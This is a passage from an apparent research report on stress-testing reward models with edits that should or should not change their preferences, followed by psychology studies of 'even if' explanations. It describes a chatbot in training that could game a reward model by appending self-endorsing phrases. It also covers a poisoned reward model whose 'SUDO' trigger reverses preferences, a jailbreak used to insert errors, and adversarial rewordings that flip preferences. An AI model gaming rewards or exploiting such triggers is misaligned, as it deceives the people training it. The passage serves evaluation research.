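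The three edits call for different reactions. Xu and colleagues define the ideal score as the probability that the solution is correct, given the question. With new numbers, a correct solution almost always becomes wrong, so its score should drop sharply. After a swap, all eight solutions answer the wrong question, so a good reward model has no reason to favour the one that was right before, and a developer should want to see the loss of accuracy. With the question missing, the correct score is unclear because it depends on which question the solution was meant to answer.

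The experiment with the missing question does not establish a blind spot. A test that could would use two answers whose ranking should reverse when the prompt changes. Suppose one answer recommends boiling an egg for ten minutes and another recommends six. The first is better if the prompt asks for a firm yolk, and the second is better if it asks for a runny one. If a reward model preferred the ten-minute answer under both prompts, its preference would have stayed the same after an edit that should have reversed it.

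### Wrong prompts in other reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) later tested swapped prompts on two process reward models for mathematics, which give scores between 0 and 1. After a swap, the score of Skywork's seven-billion-parameter model typically fell by about 0.8, while the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B hardly changed. The Skywork result fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that a swap eliminated the same model's benefit.

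The difference may arise because the two models learned different tasks. Skywork's estimates the chance of success, while Qwen's identifies the first wrong step, and every step can be valid even if the solution answers a different question. Whatever the cause, anyone who uses the Qwen score to decide whether an answer is right risks accepting a valid solution to the wrong question.

Tiwari and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's score dropped by the full point for some of these solutions and stayed nearly the same for many others. An average would have suggested that every error lowered the score moderately. Skywork's score generally dropped less, though its scores varied more widely. Rewording and padding didn't change either model's scores much, so a test with only harmless edits would have made both look reliable.

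General-purpose reward models do much better at detecting a wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored each response in a HelpSteer2 test set under its own prompt and under four others picked at random. On the six reward models they studied most closely, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations on average. Even prompts for a different but related task lowered it by 1.08 to 2.55.

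Comparing scores across prompts is normally risky, because Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant for each prompt. But if only these constants differed, a response's own prompt would come first only about one time in five. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every response with the same polite, empty reply. The original prompt then came first 19% to 21% of the time, so the earlier result must have come from the match between prompt and response.

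These results rule out the idea that reward models in general ignore the prompt. They are weaker evidence about whether the models respond to fine details, such as one changed number, because a random prompt usually differs from the original in almost every word.

### Subtle errors in good answers

The most direct test for blind spots puts a small error into a good answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

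If an error lowers an answer's score only from 4.48 to 4.47, the wrong version would still beat almost any competitor that the correct one beats. But a benchmark that compares the two versions directly would count the model's choice as correct, because the correct version scores higher. Accuracy on such pairs can therefore overstate how strongly a reward model penalises errors.

RM-Bench has hundreds of comparisons in four areas. For general chat, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and picked one correct and one incorrect. Neither answer is an edit of the other, so the two may differ in ways other than correctness. Each safety pair sets a suitable answer against a needless refusal or harmful content.

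Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This allows comparisons in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, the same style, or the plainer style. The last kind is the hardest, because a reward model that favours length or formatting will tend to pick the wrong answer. Guessing gives 50%. The best model in the original study and the best one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a year later, compare as follows:

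| Reward model | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Better answer plainer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The 2024 figures, which writers still quote as evidence that reward models miss subtle errors, are therefore out of date for the best models. But other recent models remain far behind. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out the differences between two answers before choosing one. The larger of their two versions averaged 76.1%, with 92.4% on safety, 75.9% on maths, 73.1% on chat and only 63.2% on code.

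A high score on RM-Bench doesn't rule out blind spots for factual errors either. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a model from the Skywork V2 family often favoured responses with hallucinated content. This may be partly because inserted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared incorrect answers that language models produced on their own with answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models struggled most when all the incorrect answers were natural. A chatbot in training makes natural errors, so a test with inserted errors probably makes reward models look better than they are.

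The difference may also exist because GPT-4o, which labeled the answers in *RewardBench 2* for accuracy, mislabeled more of the natural ones. Some apparent failures of the reward models would then be labeling errors by GPT-4o.

### Checking that the edit matters

A researcher who skips the reference judgement can easily report blind spots that do not exist. The classifier with the proof kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically edited digits. Someone who assumed that every edit had changed the digit would have counted 96 blind spots, but people saw a new digit in only 37 of the images. In most of the others, the original label was still correct.

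Edits to text fail too. Liu and colleagues started the chat part of RM-Bench with 519 suitable prompts. Human annotators checked that each good answer was correct and that the inserted error was there, and Liu and colleagues kept only the 183 prompts that passed both checks. Without these checks, many comparisons would have had no clear right answer, and a reward model that scored the two versions equally might have been correct.

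For maths and code, Liu and colleagues replaced the annotators with known answers and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. This is cheaper and more consistent, but a known answer checks only the final result, so a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning still passes. Xu and colleagues could have checked their altered numbers similarly, by solving each new problem and comparing the result with the old solution. They did not report doing so, but because the numbers were random, few solutions would have stayed correct by luck.

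A language model is the most convenient judge but the hardest to trust, because it may miss the same errors as the reward model. If it does, it will label a wrong answer as accurate, and the test will leave out the comparison that would have shown that the reward model misses the error. People should therefore check at least a sample of its verdicts, including some on answers it labeled accurate.

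## Edits that should leave the preference alone and flip it

Oversensitivity is easier to notice than a blind spot because it flips the preference instead of leaving it unchanged. The tester makes an edit that should not matter and expects a semifactual, in which the preference holds, but gets a counterfactual, in which it flips. For example, the egg answer loses to its vague competitor when "about ten minutes" is changed to "around ten minutes".

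### How often harmless-looking edits flip a preference

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes comparisons from RewardBench, a public benchmark on which the best reward models scored about 95%, and edits them in 28 ways. Nine edits are fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Ten imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target Python code, mathematics or safety. Most of the edits to the responses change both in the same way, so the better one should still score higher.

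Jiang and colleagues tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. Seven give scores, and three are language models that read both responses and name the better one. The table shows the share of comparisons that two of the scoring models ranked correctly before and after some of the edits. The Skywork model is the strongest of the ten.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
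|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Typing errors (a random letter in 30% of words) | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
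| Answer formats swapped between two maths solutions | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Prompt asks the chatbot to play an amoral character | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% |

Guessing would give 50%. The code comments are especially informative because the two versions form a controlled pair. Labelling both programs "bad" had little effect, so the collapse came from the contrast between the labels, which has no bearing on whether the code works.

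The edits also affected the models differently. Swapping the answer formats lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by more than 20 points but didn't lower the InternLM model's, while the amoral character hurt InternLM and not Skywork. The most accurate of the seven scoring models on the original comparisons was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 edits.

These figures understate the number of flips. A drop in accuracy equals the share of preferences that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. One model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, improved from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended strings such as "and true is true" to every text. The meaningless words must have flipped at least 12% of its preferences, yet this counts as a gain on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also found edits that barely changed accuracy but changed the scores a great deal, which would affect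 a training update.

### Searching for a flip

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a search for wording that a particular model reacts to. The researchers calculated which five word fragments in each response most influenced the scores, then had GPT-4o reword the text at those points while keeping its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference flipped. They also tried adding phrases from five ready-made pairs, each with a warning for the better response and an endorsement for the worse one.

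The table shows how often the search succeeded on pairs that each model had ranked correctly. The pairs come from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, rewording | HH-RLHF, added phrases | TruthfulQA, rewording | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
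| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B (trained for safety) | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The Skywork models belong to the generation that scores well on RM-Bench, so high benchmark accuracy does not prevent these flips. The poisoned model comes from earlier research, where it learned from 10% of its training comparisons to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained "SUDO". Adding that word flipped 92.5% of its correct preferences on HH-RLHF and 96.9% on TruthfulQA.

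The 41% rate counts a pair as flipped if at least one of up to 15 attempts worked, so it is not comparable with a flip rate for a single edit. The search also edits both responses, lowering one score and raising the other, and the two changes together have to exceed the margin. A chatbot in training can only raise the score of its own answer. It might well learn to add "This response is helpful and safe for general users", but it cannot add a warning to a competing response. The TruthfulQA figures also cover an unusual sample, because the Skywork models ranked only 28.4% of those pairs correctly before the edits.

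### Were the edits harmless?

A flip counts as oversensitivity only if people would have kept their preference. Swapping letters for look-alikes meets this condition because readers cannot see the change. The drop from 90% to 59% is therefore some of the clearest evidence of oversensitivity in reWordBench.

Other edits are more doubtful because they can change the meaning, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge of their everyday noise. For three of those edits, they required the new text to score at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, and for paraphrases they relied on small manual checks. In one of their examples, converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". When an edit damages the right answer more than the wrong one, a flip may be correct.

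Some of the templates are also questionable. One places the better response above the prompt and tells the chatbot to ignore that response. A user might reasonably object when the chatbot's answer is identical to the text it was told to ignore. This edit took URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B from 87% to 44%. Another template encodes the prompt by moving each letter two places along the alphabet, but the printed instruction describes a shift of 13, so a model that fails may have been unable to read the question.

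The rewording search has a similar problem. In one example, a user feels better when drunk, and the better response gently suggests other ways to handle stress. GPT-4o's rewording begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice is much the same, but the tone is flippant, and some people would mark it down for that. The paper reports no human check of the edited pairs.

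*DynaCF* edits answers more cautiously, using fixed rules instead of free rewriting. For ordinary answers, the rules remove headings, bullet points, filler and repeated sentences. For mathematics and code, they alter only the surrounding presentation. An automatic filter then rejects any edited answer whose word-fragment overlap with the original is below 55% for ordinary answers, 75% for code or 85% for mathematics. It also rejects mathematics and code edits that lose a number. This protects equations well but ordinary prose less well, because a rule could delete a useful caveat and still leave far more than 55% of the text. The researchers accept that their edits may sometimes alter useful content.

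### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The vocabulary of this research can mislead. *DynaCF* calls every edited answer a "counterfactual", whether or not the reward model's preference changes. The edits are supposed to preserve meaning, so they should leave the preference unchanged. In this report's terms, these surface edits should all be semifactuals, and any that turn out to be counterfactuals are evidence of a fault.

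"Chosen" also has a different meaning. In DynaCF it refers to the response that the human label favours, even if the reward model scores it lower. Let m be the labelled winner's score minus the loser's before the edit, and m′ the same difference afterwards. The two parts of DynaCF's sensitivity measure are then

- the margin change, Δ = |m − m′|;
- the flip indicator, F = 1 if m′ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

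The formula for F does not require m to be positive. Suppose the reward model already ranked a pair wrongly, with m = −0.3, and the edit does not change its scores, so m′ is also −0.3. Then Δ = 0 and F = 1, so the pair counts as sensitive even though the preference did not flip. The average of F is therefore a flip rate only for pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit.

DynaCF turns the resulting sensitivity, s, into a weight for the pair in training:

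w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

A pair with s = 0.4 keeps 60% of its weight, and one with s above 0.9 keeps 10%. If the rules produced no valid edit for a pair, it keeps its full weight.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Flips depend on one response being better than the other. Many questions have several equally good answers, and any clear preference between those is already a form of oversensitivity. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová and Robert Farah are all correct answers because each won a title that year. An early Skywork reward model scored them −1.3, −1.7 and −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

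The researchers separate two properties that a single accuracy figure combines. Let u be the true quality of an answer and ε the largest score difference that counts as a tie. Then

- discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b));
- specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose each step in quality adds one point to the score, and irrelevant features add or subtract up to half a point, with every amount equally likely. A better answer always scores higher, so the model would get every item right on a benchmark of right and wrong answers. But the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)², which is 81% when ε = 0.1.

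Such differences matter because common training methods compare each answer's score with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt. If equally good answers get different scores because of irrelevant features, the update favours the features that raise the score.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose rounding the scores. They run the reward model four times on each answer with a random 2% of its internal values switched off, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the scores. They then group answers whose scores are probably close and replace each score with its group's rank. The table shows the effect on the part of *RewardBench 2* where each prompt may have several correct answers.

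| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Prompts where every right answer beats every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The paper calls the loss of discriminative ability modest, which is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM. The last column is stricter, since a prompt fails if even one right answer ties with a wrong one, meaning the model didn't distinguish them.

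Rounding still helped in training. The researchers built a reward model that mainly rewarded following instructions but also rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A chatbot trained on its raw scores hedged more and more, at the expense of the task, while one trained on rounded scores hedged much less. With the four real reward models, rounding improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much. With Skywork V2, however, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs with rounded scores collapsed. This drop wasn't counted as a worse result because the collapse also raised the standard deviation to 28.3.

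### Training the model to ignore rewording

Every repair for oversensitivity makes a reward model react less to something, so it can also make the model miss differences that matter. This has already happened with image classifiers trained to resist small changes. A repair therefore needs two tests, one with edits that should not affect the preference and one with differences that should.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If y is the answer, ỹ the paraphrase and s the human rating, training minimises

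(r(y) − s)² + α (r(y) − r(ỹ))²

with α = 10. The second term alone would be satisfied by a model that gave every answer the same score, and the first term works against that. The researchers report accuracy on the original and the edited comparisons:

| Type of comparison | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
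| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The repaired model's accuracy also drops less under edits it never saw in training, such as typing errors. But its accuracy on the original comparisons fell in all four rows, and on safety it did worse than the ordinary model even on the edited comparisons. The researchers suspect that the original scores partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark, in which case losing a few points does little harm. The fall from 70.6% to 66.4% on subtle differences could equally mean that the model now misses some distinctions that matter. In a practical test, the repaired model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and a language model judge preferred its picks to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases.

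DynaCF's results are more reassuring on this point. With a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RM-Bench comparisons where both answers have the same style rose from 74.4% to 78.2%, so the model had not become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, a large gain that still only brings the model to chance.

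### Finding the flips inside the network

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* presents repairs that don't change the reward model's weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a long list of numbers (here 16,384), most of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one recognisable concept.

The researchers trained a small classifier to tell original pairs from edited pairs whose preference had flipped. For reworded HH-RLHF pairs and the larger Skywork model, its accuracy was 50.9% using the raw activity, close to guessing, and 94.6% using the autoencoder's features. On rewordings by Claude instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so part of the original accuracy probably came from recognising GPT-4o's style. The classifier also never had to separate edits that flipped the preference from edits that did not, so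 it may detect editing in general. Semifactuals from the same search would have provided a control for this.

Feature steering, one of the repairs, suppresses the 200 features that the edits raised most. Residual correction, another repair, adds a learned adjustment to each score, and training pushes that adjustment towards zero for unedited answers. On the larger Skywork model, residual correction restored 81.3% of the HH-RLHF preferences that added phrases had flipped, but only 20.5% of those that rewording had flipped. It kept 96.1% and 93.8% of the correct preferences on unedited pairs, and left accuracy on *RewardBench 2* almost unchanged.

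Feature steering did much more damage. After the researchers calibrated it on rewordings, the smaller Skywork model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* dropped from 83.0% to 59.6%. Its score fell from 76.6% to 53.3% on factuality and from 73.2% to 37.2% on mathematics. Its safety score held steady, so a test on safety questions alone would have missed these losses. The suppressed features evidently carried information about correctness as well as wording.

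### Taking an attribute out of the score

A developer who already knows which attributes should not matter can try to remove them from the score. PRISM, the method that Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced, does this during training. It measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, using GPT-4o to rate the less tangible ones, and then minimises

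−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(score, feature)²

Here m is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. K measures how alike the two responses are on the listed features, from near 0 for very different responses to 1 for identical ones. A high K makes the penalty slightly larger, so the network learns a little more from pairs that these features cannot explain. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, moving K from 0 to 1 when m = 1 increases the gradient on the scores by less than 10%. The last term penalises any correlation between the score and a feature across a batch of responses.

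The finished model still seems to rely on style on RM-Bench. It was right in 90.6% of comparisons where the better answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 46.9% where the better answer had the plainer one. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both. Ye and colleagues treat the near-zero correlation between the model's scores and length, tone or sycophancy as evidence that it no longer relies on those shortcuts. But scores can apparently have almost no correlation with style across a set of answers and still depend strongly on it within a single comparison.

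Zero correlation is not always desirable. If complete answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers based only on completeness will give longer ones higher scores on average. Forcing the correlation to zero would make it deduct points for length or fail to penalise some of the missing content. The concern is greater for GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity, which are also on the list of features. Penalising a correlation with helpfulness pushes the reward model away from something it is supposed to measure.

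PRISM's broad results show no general loss of sensitivity. It averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for a standard model of the same size from RLHFlow, the project that also compiled PRISM's training data. But these averages combine many kinds of difference, and the main experiments do not test whether the model still reacts when an answer becomes less helpful and nothing else changes.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit a finished reward model instead. The last step in such a model is usually a weighted sum, r = w · h + b, where h is a list of numbers that represents the response. For each attribute a, such as length or confidence, they estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. They then remove some of the weight in that direction:

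w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

Suppose h has two numbers, w = (2, 1), and length corresponds to C = (1, 0). With λ = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and movement along C no longer affects the score. Now suppose correcting a factual error moves h by (0.5, 0.2). The correction used to add 1.2 points and now adds 0.2. The edit removed most of the score's sensitivity to the error along with its sensitivity to length, because the two overlap in h.

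BiasReducer guards against this by picking, for each attribute, the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most influence the scores there, without using preference labels. The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench comparisons where the better answer is plainer in style, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human preferences that conflict with style.

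The safeguard tests for lost sensitivity, but only on average. If few of the held-out comparisons depend on a factual error, the model could become insensitive to such errors and stay within the limit. The labels in those comparisons may also share the bias, so that some of the accuracy the limit protects comes from favouring long answers. The three benchmarks in the main results concentrate on bias and leave out the RM-Bench comparisons in which both answers have the same style, where reduced sensitivity to errors would be easiest to see.

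Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots with an edited reward model. Both became less wordy and less sycophantic than chatbots trained with the original. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, rated the quality of one higher than its counterpart (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and the other about the same (4.01 against 4.02). This makes a severe loss of sensitivity unlikely, though a general quality rating could miss a modest rise in factual errors.

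A more direct check would reuse the subtle errors from RM-Bench. The researcher would insert an error into each answer without changing its length or style, and measure the resulting drop in score both before and after the repair. If the drop shrinks relative to the typical margin, the repair has weakened the model's reaction to errors. Developers can also train for both goals together. The Crome method does this by combining pairs whose differences should matter with neutral pairs, whose differences should not.

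## How people read "even if" explanations

Suppose an auditor who did not run the tests reads that a reward model would have preferred an answer even if it had been rude. This can be true whether the rudeness lowered the score, raised it or left it unchanged. Psychologists have studied what people conclude from such sentences, and Jiang and colleagues cite this research to support their own interpretation of semifactuals.

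### The runner and the painkiller

In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) made the first systematic comparison of "if only" and "even if" thoughts. They asked 367 students at Trinity College Dublin to imagine being an Olympic runner who sprains an ankle the day before a race. The runner can take an established painkiller, whose side effects include nausea and drowsiness, or a newer one whose side effects are not yet known. The runner picks the established drug, feels sick and tired on race day, and finishes fourth, a tenth of a second behind the bronze medallist.

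McCloy and Byrne split the students into nine groups of about 40 by varying two things in three ways each. Some students read that other athletes had taken the newer drug without side effects, some read that those athletes had the same side effects, and the rest read nothing about this. Some students also completed a thought beginning "if only", some completed one beginning "even if", and the rest completed neither. All the students then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they regretted the choice of drug, how bad they felt, how much they blamed themselves, and how far the choice had led to the missed medal.

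| | Cause | Regret | Feeling bad | Self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thought completed** | | | | |
| "Even if" | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 | 4.85 |
| "If only" | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 | 5.35 |
| Neither | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 | 5.25 |
| **Newer drug's side effects** | | | | |
| The same | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 | 4.99 |
| No information | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 | 5.24 |
| None | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 | 5.25 |

Completing an "even if" thought lowered the causal rating by a statistically reliable 0.85 compared with completing no thought. The average rating was also lower after "if only" thoughts than after no thought, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the 0.41 difference between "if only" and "even if".

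Information about the newer drug had a larger effect. The causal rating fell by 0.99 when the other drug had the same side effects and rose by 0.98 when it had none, and both changes were reliable. This half of the experiment is closer to an "even if" explanation of an AI system, because the students learned how an alternative had turned out instead of making up a thought about it. When the side effects were the same, the average still fell only to 4.26, near the middle of the scale. A rating of 1 would have meant that the choice played no causal role, so the typical student still saw it as a cause, though a weaker one.

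The effect of completing a thought is harder to interpret because students could finish the sentence however they liked. Many mentioned the accident in training or other events, while the causal question was only about the drug. McCloy and Byrne suggest this as a reason why "if only" thoughts did not raise the rating, but it could also explain part of the drop after "even if" thoughts. Thinking about the accident may make the drug seem less important, whichever words begin the sentence. Comparing "even if" with "if only" thoughts is therefore the best way to isolate the effect of "even if", but the difference between them was not reliable.

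### What later summaries leave out

Summaries of the experiment often describe a neater contrast than the data support. An earlier report of it, *Thinking about What Might Have Been*, says in its abstract that "if only" thoughts increase judgements of causality, and the 2002 paper's abstract makes a similar claim. The published ratings support this only for students who learned that the newer drug had no side effects. McCloy and Byrne assume that this information led those students to think "if only" without being asked.

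Byrne's (2016) review of the field, *Counterfactual Thought*, correctly describes the effect of the information but omits that completing an "if only" thought had no reliable effect. Aryal and Keane write that semifactual thoughts reduce regret. Regret did fall when the newer drug had the same side effects, but the smaller drop after "even if" thoughts was not reliable.

Mandel's (2003) experiments in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* give another reason for caution. Most earlier studies had not checked whether "if only" thinking affects causal judgements more than thinking about what happened. Mandel asked some participants what a person could have done to change an outcome, and others what the person had done to bring it about. Both groups then rated how far the person had caused the outcome, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control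 over it, and Mandel averaged the four ratings.

In the first experiment, 192 students recalled a conflict in their own lives. The two kinds of thinking had similar effects overall, but for conflicts from the past month, thinking about the facts led to higher ratings. The second experiment, with 96 students, added a group that received no instruction. When students judged another person's role, both kinds of thinking raised ratings by similar amounts compared with that group. The third experiment, with 160 students and a story about a car accident, again showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of thinking.

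Mandel's results suggest that directing attention to someone's actions can make those actions seem more causal, whether or not people imagine an alternative. None of the three experiments tested "even if" thoughts, but they show that a good test of an "even if" explanation needs a comparison group that receives the same facts without the "even if".

### Why "even if" sounds like a denial

McCloy and Byrne explain their findings with the theory of mental models, according to which people understand a sentence by picturing a small number of possibilities. For an "if only" or "even if" sentence, they picture what happened and what might have happened:

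| Sentence | What happened | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| "If only he had jumped, he would have caught the ball" | no jump, no catch | jump, catch |
| "Even if he had jumped, he would not have caught the ball" | no jump, no catch | jump, no catch |

The jump looks like a cause in the "if only" case because the player catches the ball only by jumping, but it seems to make no difference in the "even if" case, where the player misses the ball either way.

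Some of the evidence for this account comes from the conclusions people draw. When people hear "if he jumped, he did not catch the ball" and then learn that he did not catch it, some conclude that he jumped, which does not follow. McCloy and Byrne cite research from 2001 in which people drew this conclusion less often when the sentence began with "even if", presumably because they also pictured him missing the ball without jumping. Byrne's review cites a 2008 study by Moreno-Ríos and colleagues that also found that people draw different inferences from "even if" and "if only" sentences.

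The two pictures leave out how close the player came. Suppose the ball passed a metre above his hand, and a jump would have raised the hand by half a metre. He would have missed the ball even if he had jumped, but the jump would have halved the gap. Someone who pictures only a catch or a miss will overlook this, as an auditor will overlook a change in the margin by looking only at which answer won.

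People sometimes see something as a cause even when the outcome would have been the same without it. Mandel describes an earlier experiment about a man who is poisoned and then dies in an unrelated car crash. The poison would have killed him even if he had not crashed, yet participants named the crash as the main cause of his death. They apparently gave more weight to how he had died than to the fact that he would have died anyway. Similarly, an auditor who sees how an edit changed the score may be less likely to dismiss the edit when the preference stays the same.

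### Which alternatives people choose

McCloy and Byrne's second experiment tested which alternatives come to mind when people think "even if". The 117 students read a story about Philip, who orders one of three ice-cream sundaes and has an allergic reaction to an ingredient, and a similar story about a restaurant. They completed a thought beginning "if only" for one story and "even if" for the other. Changing the ingredient changed which of the other two dishes would have been safe.

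When one alternative dish was safe and the other was unsafe, the two phrases led to nearly opposite choices. Of the "if only" thoughts, 58% were about the safe dish and 8% about the unsafe one. Of the "even if" thoughts, 54% were about the unsafe dish and 15% about the safe one. Most people evidently use "even if" for alternatives that would not have changed the outcome, which is also how AI researchers use "semifactual".

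When every dish contained the ingredient, 51% of "even if" thoughts mentioned no particular dish. A typical one was that Philip would have had the reaction even if he had chosen something else. In this version, 64% of "if only" thoughts changed the facts instead, for example by imagining that Philip had no allergy. When both other dishes were safe, McCloy and Byrne expected "if only" thoughts to focus on those dishes, but the largest share (37%) again changed the facts.

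The students' general "something else" was justified because they could see the whole menu. An auditor who reads that a preference survived one rude edit has seen only one of very many possible edits. An auditor who generalises in the same way will form a belief about rudeness in general from a result about one insult.

Bennett noted that "even" signals an extreme case, so a reader may assume that the tester picked a very rude version and that milder rudeness would matter less. But software that attaches "even if" to every edit that doesn't flip a preference will also attach it to trivial edits.

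"Even if" explanations may also discourage further investigation. According to Aryal and Keane, a 2008 paper by Green showed that semifactuals can help dissuade people from acting. An applicant who learns that the bank would have refused even a $10,000 loan may reasonably stop asking for smaller amounts, but an auditor who stops testing for rudeness after one unchanged preference could miss a serious fault.

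### Which explanations people prefer

Studies of AI explanations have mostly asked people what they find useful. Kenny and Huang, who proposed searching for semifactuals that benefit the user, ran what they describe as the first user study in explainable AI to compare semifactuals directly with counterfactuals. Fifteen people looked at three accepted and three refused loan applications. For each, they saw one explanation of each kind and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5:

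| | Loan accepted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| Semifactual | 3.60 | 2.60 |
| Counterfactual | 2.33 | 4.53 |

The ratings make sense for someone who wants a loan. After a refusal, a counterfactual shows how to get the loan, while a semifactual shows only what would not have helped. After an acceptance, a semifactual might show that the applicant could have made a smaller down payment and still been approved.

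For an accepted loan, the counterfactual shows how much worse the application could have been before the bank refused it. This explanation received the lowest rating in the study, but it is similar to the margin, which an auditor needs to interpret an unchanged preference. What applicants find useful is therefore a poor guide to what an audit report should contain. Kenny and Huang also acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness and did not show an actual benefit.

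Aryal and Keane ran two studies in 2026, each with 15 people and 32 loan scenarios. In the first, people chose between a plain semifactual and one that also named the feature that kept the outcome the same, such as a fair credit score. They chose the fuller version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for refused ones.

In the second study, both explanations were plain, but Aryal and Keane's algorithm rated one good and the other bad. People chose the good one 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another feature matters even when the explanation does not name it. A simpler possibility is that the good explanations changed the main feature more. Most people would probably rather learn that they could borrow $65,000 than $30,000.

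The first study leaves a similar question open. Its fuller explanation was also longer and included a reason, so people might have liked any plausible reason, even a wrong one. Pairing some semifactuals with a feature picked at random would have tested this.

The first study's results are also less certain than its reported p-values (below 0.0001) suggest. If each of the 15 people had made only one choice, a split of 69% to 31% could easily have been chance, so the tests must have treated all 240 choices for each loan outcome as independent. But each person made 16 of those choices, and one person's choices tend to be alike.

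None of these three studies tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model. People can prefer an explanation that leaves them with a false belief, especially if the explanation is simple and sounds complete.

### Which explanations improve understanding

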